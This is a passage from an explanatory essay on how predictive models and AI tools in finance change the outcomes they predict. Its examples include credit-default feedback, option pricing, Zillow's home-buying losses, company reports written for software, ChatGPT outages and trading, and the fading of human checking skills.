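The planning programs profited by estimating how their own trades would change the market. Most prediction models in finance leave such effects out. They are trained on past records and assume that the prediction can't affect the outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. But a lender that expects a default usually charges the borrower more or refuses the loan, and either decision can change the outcome.

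In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed source, D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the data that appear once a model with settings θ is in use. Two lenders with different models would therefore collect different repayment records even if they served identical customers.

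### A lender that retrains its model

Suppose 4% of a lender's borrowers default at its standard interest rate. The lender then adds a surcharge that rises with each borrower's predicted risk, and some borrowers can't afford the higher payments:

next default rate = 4% + 0.5 × predicted rate

The first model learns from records that predate the surcharge, so it predicts that 4% of borrowers will default. The surcharge based on that prediction raises the default rate to 6%. When the lender retrains the model on the new records, the model predicts 6%, and 7% default. The next round of retraining leads to 7.5%, and the rate eventually settles at 8%, where the prediction and the outcome match.

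By then the model is perfectly calibrated. It predicts that 800 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 800 do. But only 400 would have defaulted without the surcharge, so using the model caused half the defaults. The usual accuracy test compares the model's predictions with records that weren't used to train it. The borrowers in those records also paid the surcharge, so the test can't reveal the harm.

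The loop also magnifies a recession's effect on defaults. If, without a surcharge, a recession would raise the default rate from 4% to 6%, then with the surcharge the settled rate rises from 8% to 12%. The arithmetic is the same as for forced sales with k at 0.5, but each round takes months or years because the lender has to wait for loans to default.

Predictions can also work in borrowers' favour. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) point out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that if a model predicted less risk, loans could become cheaper, and some apparently risky borrowers would then manage to repay them.

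### Stable models and the best model

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit for the data that its own use produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once each had changed the data in its own way. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the error of model θ on a record Z, the definitions are:

- Stable: θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over records from D(θ_S).
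- Optimal: θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over records from D(θ).

In the first definition, the data stay fixed while the lender looks for a better model. In the second, they change with every model it considers. The table applies both to the lending example, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0:

| Predicted rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.040 |
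| 4% | 6% | 0.057 |
| 6% | 7% | 0.065 |
| 8% | 8% | 0.074 |

Only the 8% model is stable, but it has the largest error in the table. The optimal model predicts 0%, which is four percentage points too low, but it leads to no surcharge, and borrowers are easier to predict when almost all of them repay. Retraining would never produce this model, because a prediction above 0% fits any set of records better.

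"Optimal" refers only to prediction error, not to what is good for borrowers or even for the lender. In a riskier group, where 30% would default without a surcharge and the rest of the formula is the same, the stable prediction is 60%. But the prediction with the lowest error is 100%, which raises the actual default rate to 80%. A lender that cared only about accuracy would therefore choose the prediction that makes more of these borrowers default, because their outcomes are then easier to predict.

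### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's settings change. β limits how quickly the error's slope can change as the settings or the data change, and γ is the error's minimum upward curvature around the best-fitting settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, β equals γ and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round.

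If ε were 1, the default rate would go from 4% to 8%, 12% and 16%, and keep climbing until the lender expected everyone to default. Retraining can also alternate forever between two predictions if each one makes itself wrong. Suppose a bank's model rates one type of payment as safe, so the bank stops checking it and fraudsters start using it. The retrained model rates the payment as dangerous, the bank resumes its checks, the fraudsters leave, and the next model rates it as safe again.

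When the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal models must be close together. But the guaranteed limit on the gap between them can be too high to be useful. In the lending example, the limit is 100 percentage points, while the true gap is eight.

The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A real lender's records change with the economy and with its rivals' models, so the lender may be retraining towards a target that keeps moving.

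### Borrowers who leave or adapt

A surcharge can make a lender's records look worse even if it doesn't cause anyone to default. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market in which safer borrowers are the most sensitive to price. Higher rates drive them away, so the next round of training uses data from a riskier group.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that a lender could account for the effect of interest rates by predicting the chance of default at each possible rate. The lender in the example could measure this effect by waiving the surcharge for 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers. About 40 of them would default, instead of 80 with the surcharge, which would show that the surcharge raises the default rate from 4% to 8%.

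The survey considers it harder to deal with applicants who change their behaviour to suit the model, for instance by altering their payment patterns. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this using real credit records. Their simulated applicants could change some details, such as how many credit lines they had open, but these changes did not affect whether they repaid. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reports a similar test of error ranges that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Ranges based on old records fell well short of 90% once applicants adapted, while a method that allowed for their reaction stayed close to 90% by using wider ranges. In both tests the researchers chose how strongly applicants would react, so neither measures how real borrowers behave.

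### Refused applicants

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) describes this problem on Prosper, an American website where investors fund personal loans. Investors funded only some requests and wanted higher rates from borrowers they thought riskier. The repayment records therefore covered only the borrowers investors had chosen, at rates that already reflected predictions about whether they would repay.

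The lender in the first section earned £80 on a good loan, lost £600 on a bad one and refused anyone whose chance of default was above about 11.8%. Suppose its model estimates a 15% default rate in one town because a factory closed there, but the town has since recovered and the true rate is 6%. The lender turns down 1,000 applicants, missing an average profit of £39 on each, and never finds the mistake in its records because it can't see whether they would have repaid. If it had instead estimated 6% in a town where the true rate was 15%, it would have seen about 150 defaults per 1,000 loans and corrected its model. Mistakes that lead to refusals therefore last longer, much as the Q-learning programs stopped learning about the fund once they had left it.

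The lender can fill the gap by approving some applicants at random. On 100 loans in the town, it would lose about £2,200 on average if the model was right and gain about £3,900 if the true rate was 6%.

Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* (2010) reports their experiment with a South African lender, which randomly approved some applicants it would otherwise have narrowly refused. There was some evidence that these loans were profitable, and the borrowers ended up better off on a range of measures despite paying about 200% annual interest. A refusal may therefore hide an applicant's true risk and also increase it, by leaving them worse off when they apply to the next lender. The result comes from one lender and applies only to people near its cutoff.

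### Whether higher rates cause defaults

The 0.5 in the lending formula is an illustration, and the true figure seems to vary a lot between types of loan. The effect is large for mortgages. In *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default* (2017), Andreas Fuster and Paul Willen studied American mortgages whose interest rates had automatically reset to much lower levels. Halving a borrower's payment reduced the risk of falling behind by more than half.

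*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) reports an experiment with small consumer loans in South Africa. The lender offered loans at random interest rates to 58,000 former customers, then lowered the rate for some of those who accepted. This separated the effect of the rate on who borrowed from its effect on whether they repaid. The evidence for both effects was fairly weak, and a promise of cheap future loans did more to improve repayment.

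Companies can face the same loop through their credit ratings. Gustavo Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013) models how a downgrade raises a company's borrowing costs, which makes it more likely to default. In the model, even if the rating agency is always accurate, a small piece of bad news can lead to a downgrade of several grades or immediate default.

### Option prices and the Black-Scholes formula

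The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that a formula can also change market prices so that they fit it better. His example was the formula for option prices that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The formula calculates what the option is worth from the share price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price will swing. Traders can look up all of these except the last.

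If the interest rate is zero, a one-year option to buy a £100 share for £100 is worth £7.97 under the formula when the share price swings by 20% a year, and £9.95 when it swings by 25%. Traders can use the formula in reverse, so an option selling for £9.95 implies swings of 25%. All options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same figure.

According to MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), option prices often didn't fit the Black-Scholes formula when Chicago's options exchange opened in 1973. Fischer Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders used on the exchange floor to spot options that were cheap or expensive compared with others. If one option's price implied swings of 20% in a stock and another's implied 25%, a trader could buy the first and sell the second. Such trades brought the two implied figures closer together whether or not the formula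 was right. By the late 1970s prices fit the formula well, and they continued to do so until 1987.

The improvement has other possible explanations. In those years trading became cheaper, and borrowing money and selling short became easier, so the market came to resemble the one the formula assumes. MacKenzie accepts that this played a part. Traders may also have been able to find similar prices without the formula. Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh, in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black-Scholes* (2006), found that investors in Johannesburg in the early twentieth century had a good intuitive grasp of what such contracts were worth. MacKenzie's best evidence is that traders used the sheets to decide what to buy and sell. This makes some effect on prices very likely, but doesn't show how large it was.

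The fit broke down after the crash of October 1987. Options that protect against a large fall became more expensive than the formula implied, and they have generally stayed that way. The formula assumes that prices move without sudden jumps. Portfolio insurers relied on the same theory, so if their selling deepened the crash, use of the theory helped to cause the kind of jump it ruled out. MacKenzie calls this counterperformativity, meaning that using a model makes the world less like the model. How well the term applies depends on how much portfolio insurance added to the crash, which remains disputed.

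### Zillow's published estimates

The American property website Zillow publishes an estimated value, called the Zestimate, for each home it lists. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, used updates to Zillow's algorithm to isolate the effect of this number on sale prices. If a home's Zestimate was $10,000 higher, its expected sale price was about $1,500 higher. In turn, when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes went up by $2,000 or more.

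By these figures, mistakes about individual homes should fade. An extra $2,000 on a similar home's Zestimate raises its sale price by only about $300, and most of those homes won't be sold for years. Malik and Manzoor don't expect the loop to cause price bubbles either.

Malik and Manzoor worry more about overconfidence. Suppose a Zestimate is $20,000 too high and raises the sale price by $3,000. Zillow then compares the estimate with the sale price and measures an error of only $17,000. If it then displays a narrower error range, sellers may trust the estimate more, which makes the measured error smaller still. In their model, this can continue until sale prices follow the estimates and have nothing to do with what buyers would otherwise pay. Their data support the model's two starting assumptions, that people rely on Zestimates and that recent sales change Zestimates, but not this extreme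 result.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow also bought homes, using an algorithm to help set its offers, and tried to resell them within months. Companies that do this are called iBuyers. According to Fortune (2021), Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on accurately forecasting home prices three to six months ahead.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it was closing the business. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Zillow Group (2021) reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

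Barton blamed forecasting, saying the company's error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). On its earnings call, Zillow Group said its forecasts had been wrong in both directions. It had made 5.8% on each home in the second quarter but expected to lose 5–7% in the fourth. The unexpectedly good second quarter supports Barton's explanation, since home prices can rise faster or slower than forecast, whereas better-informed sellers would only have cost the company money.

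But Zillow's managers may have added to the algorithm's errors. Investors who sued the company alleged that managers had raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to buy homes faster, according to a court order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024). The order does not find that this is true. Inman reported that Zillow hoped to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. An extra 7% on such a home is $28,000, almost as much as the $31,000 write-down. Since 7% was the alleged maximum, the average effect would have been smaller.

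### What the sellers knew

A company that buys homes can lose money even if its valuations are right on average. Suppose two homes look identical in the data and Zillow offers $400,000 for each. One is worth $420,000 and the other, which has noisy neighbours, is worth $380,000. The owner of the first home turns the offer down and the owner of the second accepts, so Zillow loses $20,000. Economists call this adverse selection.

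*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found signs of it in records of home sales from 2013 to 2018. iBuyers avoided the homes that were hardest to value from data and earned the least on the ones they bought. They paid about 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes, a discount that people in a hurry to move were willing to accept. A co-author wrote for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just over 5% can be enough to attract problem homes.

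Adverse selection probably got worse in 2021 because homes were selling so fast. An owner in a hurry may accept a low offer for a good home when the usual wait is 90 days, but has much less reason to when it is 30. In Buchak and colleagues' model of such a fast market, about 80% of the homes an iBuyer judges to be good turn out not to be. By June 2021, homes typically found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Other iBuyers seem to have bought less in late 2021, while Zillow had kept expanding. This explanation is plausible, but Buchak and colleagues did not examine the homes Zillow bought that year, so they can't say how much of the loss it accounts for.

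### Whether Zillow's purchases moved prices

Zillow's purchases could have made its own forecasts wrong. By bidding for many homes in one area, it might have pushed up local prices, and its algorithm would then have used those prices to estimate higher values for homes there. Once Zillow stopped buying, prices could have dropped back.

iBuyers were probably too small to do this nationally. Together they made 1.6% of American home purchases in the third quarter of 2021, according to Virginia Realtors' *What's Next for iBuying as Zillow Exits the Market?*, though their share reached 5–6% in Raleigh and Phoenix. Harrison, Seiler and Yang (2024), in *The Impact of iBuyers on Housing Market Dynamics*, found that iBuyers raised local prices by up to 2.8%. On a $400,000 home that is $11,200, or about a third of Zillow's write-down per home. This is an upper limit, since it uses the largest effect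 they found and attributes all of it to Zillow.

Buchak and colleagues also found that prices rose where iBuyers entered, including for homes that iBuyers never owned, but the size of the effect is unclear. In the 2022 version of their paper, they estimate that prices rise by 1.4% for each percentage point of iBuyers' market share, which is almost nine times what their model predicts. The model predicts a rise of 0.8% at a share of 4.88%, or about 0.16% per percentage point, but they miscalculate this as 1.6% and consider it close to their estimate.

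Zillow is therefore a better example of bad forecasts and bad buying decisions than of performative prediction. Its purchases may have raised some local prices, but these studies don't isolate the effect of Zillow's own buying in 2021.

### One number for the whole market

Meng and Chen's model of April 2026 is the most ambitious attempt to measure such feedback across the stock market. Their equivalent of k, the number behind the forced-sales multiplier, is called r:

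r = (AI adoption × similarity of signals × feedback) / price impact

Because the three terms in the numerator of r are multiplied together, there is no extra loss if any of them is zero. For example, if AI systems made similar mistakes but prices had no effect on what companies were really worth, the mistakes would make prices more erratic but would not reinforce themselves.

| Part of r | Value | Where the value comes from |
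|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | 0.70 | Inferred from how similar institutions' shareholdings have become |
| Similarity of signals | 0.60 | Inferred from how alike the returns of institutions that mention AI in their filings are |
| Feedback | 0.28 | Inferred from how long prices stay away from values based on analysts' forecasts |
| Price impact | No direct measurement | Calculated inside the model |

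Meng and Chen measure the similarity of shareholdings directly, using 99.5 million entries in American institutions' quarterly filings. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average similarity between two large institutions rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the years to 2022. The overlap between their ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. The growth of index funds and of a few huge technology companies could also have caused these increases. Meng and Chen try to adjust for both, but accept that they can't rule out every other cause. Quarterly filings can't show what happens during a crash that lasts minutes, and the paper's figures for price moves within a day come from the model.

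The feedback estimate is the weakest, as they acknowledge. In the model, if a share price is £10 below a company's true value, that value falls by £2.80 in the next period, for example because a low share price makes borrowing harder. This equation leaves out retraining, which is supposed to drive the loop. Meng and Chen estimate the 0.28 from how slowly gaps between prices and estimated values close, but gaps can also close slowly because investors take time to learn. If learning explained half of the 0.28, the extra loss in a crash would be about 8–21% instead of 18–54%.

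The price impact term is a problem too. The three estimates multiply to about 0.12, so price impact has to be between 0.34 and 0.78 to produce the reported r values of 0.15 to 0.35. Dividing by price impact also means that r rises when orders move prices less, which is the opposite of what happens with forced sales. Meng and Chen say that AI adoption makes markets thinner, but in their equations adoption reduces price impact, which normally means a market has become deeper.

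One of Meng and Chen's tests could help separate this mechanism from forced selling by funds with borrowed money. If AI systems share the same errors at all times, the returns of institutions that use them should differ about as much in a crisis as in calm periods. If forced selling is the cause, returns should spread out in a crisis, because funds have to sell at different speeds. The spread between AI users' returns was 1.08 times as large in stressed quarters as in calm ones, which is not a statistically significant change. For other institutions, it was 1.41 times as large. This fits their model, but the data include few stressed quarters. To measure the feedback itself, Meng and Chen suggest studying how prices change when an AI supplier's outage suddenly leaves its customers without predictions.

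## How companies, analysts and human judgement adapt to the machines

An outage can also show whether a program's effects will last. The program caused only a passing shock if the market returns to normal once the program stops, but it has distorted the market if companies or people have changed how they work in the meantime and the effect persists. Trading and lending programs rely on companies to report on their business, on analysts to research what shares are worth, and on people to check the programs' output. Like price quoting, these are complementary processes, and each can change once people expect software to do the reading.

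### Company reports written for software

American listed companies file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC, which posts them online. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) asked in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* whether companies write differently when they expect programs to read these reports. They matched the SEC's download records for 2003–2016 to about 360,000 reports. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day, then added up each report's machine downloads over its first seven days online.

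Machines' share of report downloads rose from about a third in 2003 to more than 90% in 2017, according to Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. This is an upper limit on machine reading, since a program may download a report and never analyse it. But the measure does seem to capture trading programs, because when machine downloads doubled, the first trade after a report's release came about seven seconds sooner.

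Companies that expected more machine downloads wrote reports that were easier for software to process, for example by separating tables clearly from text. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, readability for software was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads made no meaningful difference.

Companies also changed their wording. Researchers had long measured a text's tone by counting words that a general list compiled at Harvard classed as negative, including "tax", "cost" and "liability". In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial reports, and investors built it into their software. Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine downloads then cut their use of words on the new list, compared with companies that had few. Their use of words on the Harvard list did not fall, and by one estimate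 it rose slightly. If the companies had simply had better news to report, both counts should have fallen, so they were probably writing for the software.

The same companies cut back on words that Loughran and McDonald had linked to lawsuits and uncertainty. In about 43,000 recordings of calls with investors, managers who expected more machine listeners also sounded more positive. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, reports became less negative as measured by BERT. In a later version of the study, Cao and colleagues found that companies changed their tone more when they needed to raise money or faced less risk of being sued.

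### How a warning sign loses its value

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies are heading for trouble, and a program flags reports that contain many negative words. The troubled companies then learn which words it counts, and half of those it would have flagged rewrite their reports:

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled companies flagged | 70 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Sound companies flagged | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
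| Chance that a flagged company is in trouble | 44% | 28% |
| Chance that an unflagged company is in trouble | 3.6% | 7.4% |

If every company had cut its negative words by the same proportion, the program could have lowered its threshold with no loss of accuracy. The signal gets worse when troubled companies rewrite more than sound ones, or when some companies are better at rewriting than others. Companies that need to raise money have a strong reason to hide bad news, so the later findings suggest that the signal did get worse. But the change in wording doesn't show how much accuracy investors' software lost.

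Training the software on old reports won't solve the problem, because companies wrote those reports before there was software to tailor them to. Swapping single words works less well on newer language models, but a company can now run a draft through a public model and revise it until the response is favourable.

Some of these changes are useful. The average annual report grew from under 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017, and nobody can read thousands of reports that long. Clear tables help any investor with suitable software, and prices adjust faster after a report when there is more algorithmic trading. But Foucault and colleagues also report that the gap between buying and selling prices widens just after a report appears, especially for shares that machines trade heavily, apparently because market makers fear traders who can process the report faster. The easier formatting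 still looks mostly beneficial, but the change in tone is harder to defend.

If investors abandoned the software, companies could go back to plainer wording in their next report. But the reports they had already rewritten would remain in the records used to train later models, so part of the distortion would last.

### Why prices can't reflect everything

A good analyst could see through careful wording, but somebody has to pay for the work. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that this cost limits how accurate prices can be. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. Prices would then reflect no research, and a fund that did some could profit. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough for the profit from research to cover its cost.

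Suppose research on a company costs £10,000, and a fund that does it can trade 10,000 shares before the share price reaches its true value. The research is profitable only if the price is wrong by more than £1, so smaller errors remain. If software cuts the cost to £2,000, funds will correct any error above 20p.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, some investors pay a cost c to learn about an asset's future return, while others see only its price. When neither group has a reason to switch, the variance of the return, a measure of uncertainty, satisfies:

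variance for investors who see only the price / variance for investors who paid = e^(2ac)

If investors' aversion to risk (a) multiplied by the cost of information (c) is 0.1, those who see only the price face 22% more variance than those who paid for the information. If the cost halves, the difference falls to about 11%. This is a strong theoretical reason to expect AI to improve prices, since it makes information cheaper.

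But in the model, investors can buy only one kind of information. Foucault and colleagues point out that a fund can instead use its computers to predict other investors' orders, which may be profitable but adds no new information about companies to the market. Quick, rough analysis can also displace careful work. Suppose a price is £3 too low, and a program reads a report and closes most of the gap within seconds, leaving the price 80p too low. The £10,000 of research would now earn only £8,000, so no fund does it and the 80p error remains. Without the program, a fund would have done the research and the whole error would have been corrected, though more slowly.

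A study by Brian Weller, which Foucault and colleagues cite, found that in shares with more algorithmic trading, prices contained less information about company earnings before they were announced. This is some evidence that fast programs can speed up the reaction to news while discouraging others from finding it out in advance.

### Short-term and long-term forecasts

New data can also change which questions analysts study. Investors now buy "alternative data", which comes from sources other than company reports, such as card payments and satellite photos of shops' car parks. A count of parked cars helps to predict a retailer's sales next quarter but is little help in predicting its profits in ten years.

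Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2024) argue in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* that alternative data can make long-term forecasts worse. Suppose an analyst divides 40 hours a week between forecasting a company's sales next quarter and its long-term prospects. If card-spending data make each hour on the sales forecast more productive, she may move hours to it from the long-term work. But if the data let her finish the sales forecast in minutes, she could have more time for the long term, and theory alone can't settle which happens.

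The researchers measured how informative analysts' forecasts were by how much of the variation in companies' actual earnings the forecasts explained. Between 1980 and 2017, American analysts' short-term forecasts became more informative, while those for more than two years ahead became less so. These trends began well before most alternative data existed, so on their own they are weak evidence about the cause. An earlier version of the paper describes a more direct test, based on how much social media data analysts had for the companies they covered. When analysts had more of this data, their short-term forecasts tended to be better and their long-term ones worse.

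Long-term forecasts matter because they cover most of a company's value. If a company earns the same profit every year and investors discount future profits at 8% a year, about 86% of its value comes from profits more than two years away. The buyers who could stop a wave of forced selling need some idea of what the company is worth. If fewer of them have done the research, they may wait for a lower price, though the study measured forecasts rather than behaviour in a crash.

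The cause is probably the kind of data available, not machine learning itself. Foucault and colleagues describe a study in which programs trained on 60 items from companies' accounts predicted earnings one, two and three years ahead more accurately than analysts' consensus forecasts. Evidence on prices is also mixed. Over the long run, prices have become more informative for the largest American companies but less so for others. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds' use of generative AI made prices more efficient, although at first it increased the advantage of better-informed investors.

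The tests on forecasts cover only the arrival of new data, so they don't show what happens when data disappear. An analyst could return to long-term questions within days, but an employer that had stopped training industry specialists might need years to replace them.

### What happened when ChatGPT went down

Accidental outages offer a more direct test of how people use AI. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied share trading when ChatGPT stopped working. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news and for those whose institutional owners traded often.

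During the outages, trades also moved prices less, and prices varied less. Cheng and colleagues think this is because some investors rely on ChatGPT to digest news and couldn't trade on that news without it. They used each company's fall in trading to estimate how much its investors relied on AI. Where investors relied on it more, share prices better reflected the company's long-run value.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) found similar falls but reached a much less favourable conclusion. It covered 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 and focused on small investors. It compared trading in each five-minute period with trading in the same shares at the same time on the previous five days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, but signs of disagreement among them increased. Shares also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in the market explained 11.4%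 of price movements during outages, compared with 17.0% when ChatGPT was working.

Small investors often buy after prices fall and sell after they rise, which helps to steady the market. They did this several times as strongly during ChatGPT outages. When ChatGPT was available and small investors sold heavily, prices fell for some minutes and recovered over the next few days, as one would expect if the investors had overreacted. One researcher concludes that ChatGPT leads small investors to think alike.

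Both interpretations can be partly right. Professional investors may use ChatGPT to understand a long report, while small investors ask it similar questions and receive similar answers. Professor Wu, a researcher quoted by CUHK Business School, thinks AI mostly repeats what investors already believe. But that alone wouldn't explain why disagreement increased when ChatGPT went down.

The larger effects in He's study should be interpreted cautiously. The part of price swings common to the whole market fell by 27.5% during outages, which seems too much to attribute to a 5.6% fall in small investors' trading. Professionals lost access at the same time, which may explain some of the effect. The evidence of overreaction is also statistically weak, and 21 outages is a small sample, even if they contain many five-minute periods.

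These changes look temporary. Investors traded more independently as soon as ChatGPT became unavailable, so they had not lost the ability. But most had learned to invest before ChatGPT existed, and an outage is too short to show whether skills fade. Some may also have switched to other AI tools, which would make ChatGPT's influence look smaller than it was.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was a longer interruption, lasting about four weeks from 31 March 2023. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Investors evidently thought access was valuable, but whether the companies' staff had forgotten how to work without it can't be inferred from share prices.

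### When checking no longer pays

People may stop checking a model because it has improved. Suppose a lender pays £10 for a person to review each loan that its model approves, and each bad loan the reviewer catches saves £600. The average saving per review depends on how often the model is wrong and how skilled the reviewer is:

| Approvals that are wrong | Reviewer catches 80% of them | Reviewer catches 40% of them |
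|---|---|---|
| 5% | £24.00 | £12.00 |
| 3% | £14.40 | £7.20 |
| 1% | £4.80 | £2.40 |

Suppose 5% of a lender's automated approvals are wrong and human reviewers catch 80% of those errors, which makes each review worth £10. The model then improves until only 1% of approvals are wrong, and the lender sensibly stops the reviews. Years later, a recession raises the error rate to 3%. Skilled reviewers would again be worth their cost, but the lender's staff are out of practice and would catch only 40% of the errors, so the lender keeps relying on the model alone.

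Meng and Chen include a similar effect in their model of AI trading. In the standard models they consider, people's skill stays fixed, so the market can return to its old state when the original conditions return. If skill fades while most firms rely on AI, conditions have to improve further before firms return to human judgement. This is a clear explanation of how dependence could last, but Meng and Chen assume that skill fades rather than measuring it in finance.

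Evidence from medicine makes the assumption plausible. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find bowel growths. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the centres adopted it. Patients or workloads might also have changed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. A bank could run a cleaner test by hiding its model's rating from staff on a random sample of loan applications.

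Human judgement isn't always worth preserving in its old form. Foucault and colleagues cite studies in which machine forecasts were less over-optimistic than people's, and in which automated lending decisions led to fewer defaults, especially where loan officers had a personal interest in approving a loan. AI also gives small investors access to analysis they couldn't afford before.

Combining analysts and machines may still give the best results. Foucault and colleagues describe a study of 922,157 forecasts of share returns from 2001 to 2018, in which a machine was more accurate than the analyst 54.5% of the time. A version that could also use analysts' forecasts beat the original machine 54.8% of the time, so the analysts must have contributed something the machine lacked. They probably made most of their forecasts without seeing a similar model's, and that contribution will disappear if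 analysts start to copy the machine.

New staff may never learn to judge for themselves. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI assistants with Turkish secondary-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Trainee analysts may likewise keep more of the skill needed to check a model's forecast if they have to make their own first.

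## Could such failures cause a financial crisis?

If nobody at a firm can check a model's forecasts any more, its mistakes will last longer and affect more people. That is still a long way from a financial crisis, which is a systemic failure that seriously harms the wider economy, for example because banks stop lending. Automated decisions have never caused one by themselves. The argument that they could rests on five claims:

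| Claim | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Automated systems control enough money to matter | Real markets for programs with fixed rules, but little yet for autonomous AI |
| They act alike under stress | Real markets for older programs, mainly simulations for AI |
| They act faster than people can supply buyers or cash | Real markets, but mostly in falls that soon reversed |
| The losses reach leveraged institutions, payments or credit | Real markets, but in episodes with other main causes |
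| Authorities cannot respond in time | Conjecture |

All five conditions have to hold in the same episode. If each had a 70% chance of holding and they were unrelated, all five would hold only 17% of the time. In practice they are related, since faster selling also makes lenders more likely to lose money, so the combined chance would be higher.

### How much money automated systems control

Anand and colleagues say that the 60–70% of share trading done by programs is based on machine learning. This is probably an overstatement, because such figures normally include programs that follow fixed rules.

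AI with real discretion controls much less. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in a speech that 5% of asset managers surveyed this year gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Some of those managers may use AI only to make recommendations.

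Autonomous AI might be able to cause a crisis even if it controls little money, because sellers don't need to control much of a market to move it. The order at the centre of the 2010 flash crash made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in E-mini futures, but few buyers were left to absorb it. Margin rules and risk limits also automate decisions, and they already govern very large sums.

The claim is therefore sound for automation in general, but for autonomous AI it is a forecast. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) gives two reasons to expect more autonomy. Firms come to trust AI on simple, repetitive tasks, so they give it harder ones. And firms that promise to keep a person in charge of important decisions may drop the promise once rivals that don't are trading faster. Both reasons are plausible, but we can't infer from them how soon AI might gain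 this autonomy.

### Whether they act alike under stress

Some experiments suggest that AI agents would not all act alike. Language models in Hansen and Lee's experiment mostly ignored the crowd, and copies of a single model split between leaving a fund and staying in it. But in Ross and colleagues' simulated market, agents that read the same misleading commentary acted alike.

Firms relied on similar tools well before they used AI agents. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, the four largest suppliers of financial risk management systems have more than half the market, and the three largest suppliers of financial reporting and analytics software have more than 60% of theirs. Danielsson and Uthemann add that many firms buy data from the same few companies, such as Bloomberg, and that regulation requires them to collect much of the same information.

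Similar rules can matter more than similar opinions, since banks that disagree about share prices may still hit their value-at-risk limits on the same afternoon. Computer-driven funds suffered similar losses in August 2007, which is evidence of this kind of danger. For AI, the closest evidence from real markets is that shares moved together less during ChatGPT outages. Nobody has yet documented many firms' AI agents selling together in a crisis.

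### Danielsson and Uthemann's model

Danielsson and Uthemann combine several of these claims in a game like the earlier fund game. After a shock, each investor decides whether to run, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or to stay. The system can survive if no more than a fraction θ of investors run. Staying costs c, such as the interest on a loan, and pays b if there is no crisis. Running costs and pays nothing.

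Suppose c is £4 and b is £10. An investor who stays gains £6 if the system survives and loses £4 if it fails, so staying is worthwhile if the chance of survival is above 40%. When investors have only private, slightly inaccurate estimates of θ, the same reasoning as in the fund game leads to a single threshold. A crisis happens when θ is below c/b, which is 0.4 here.

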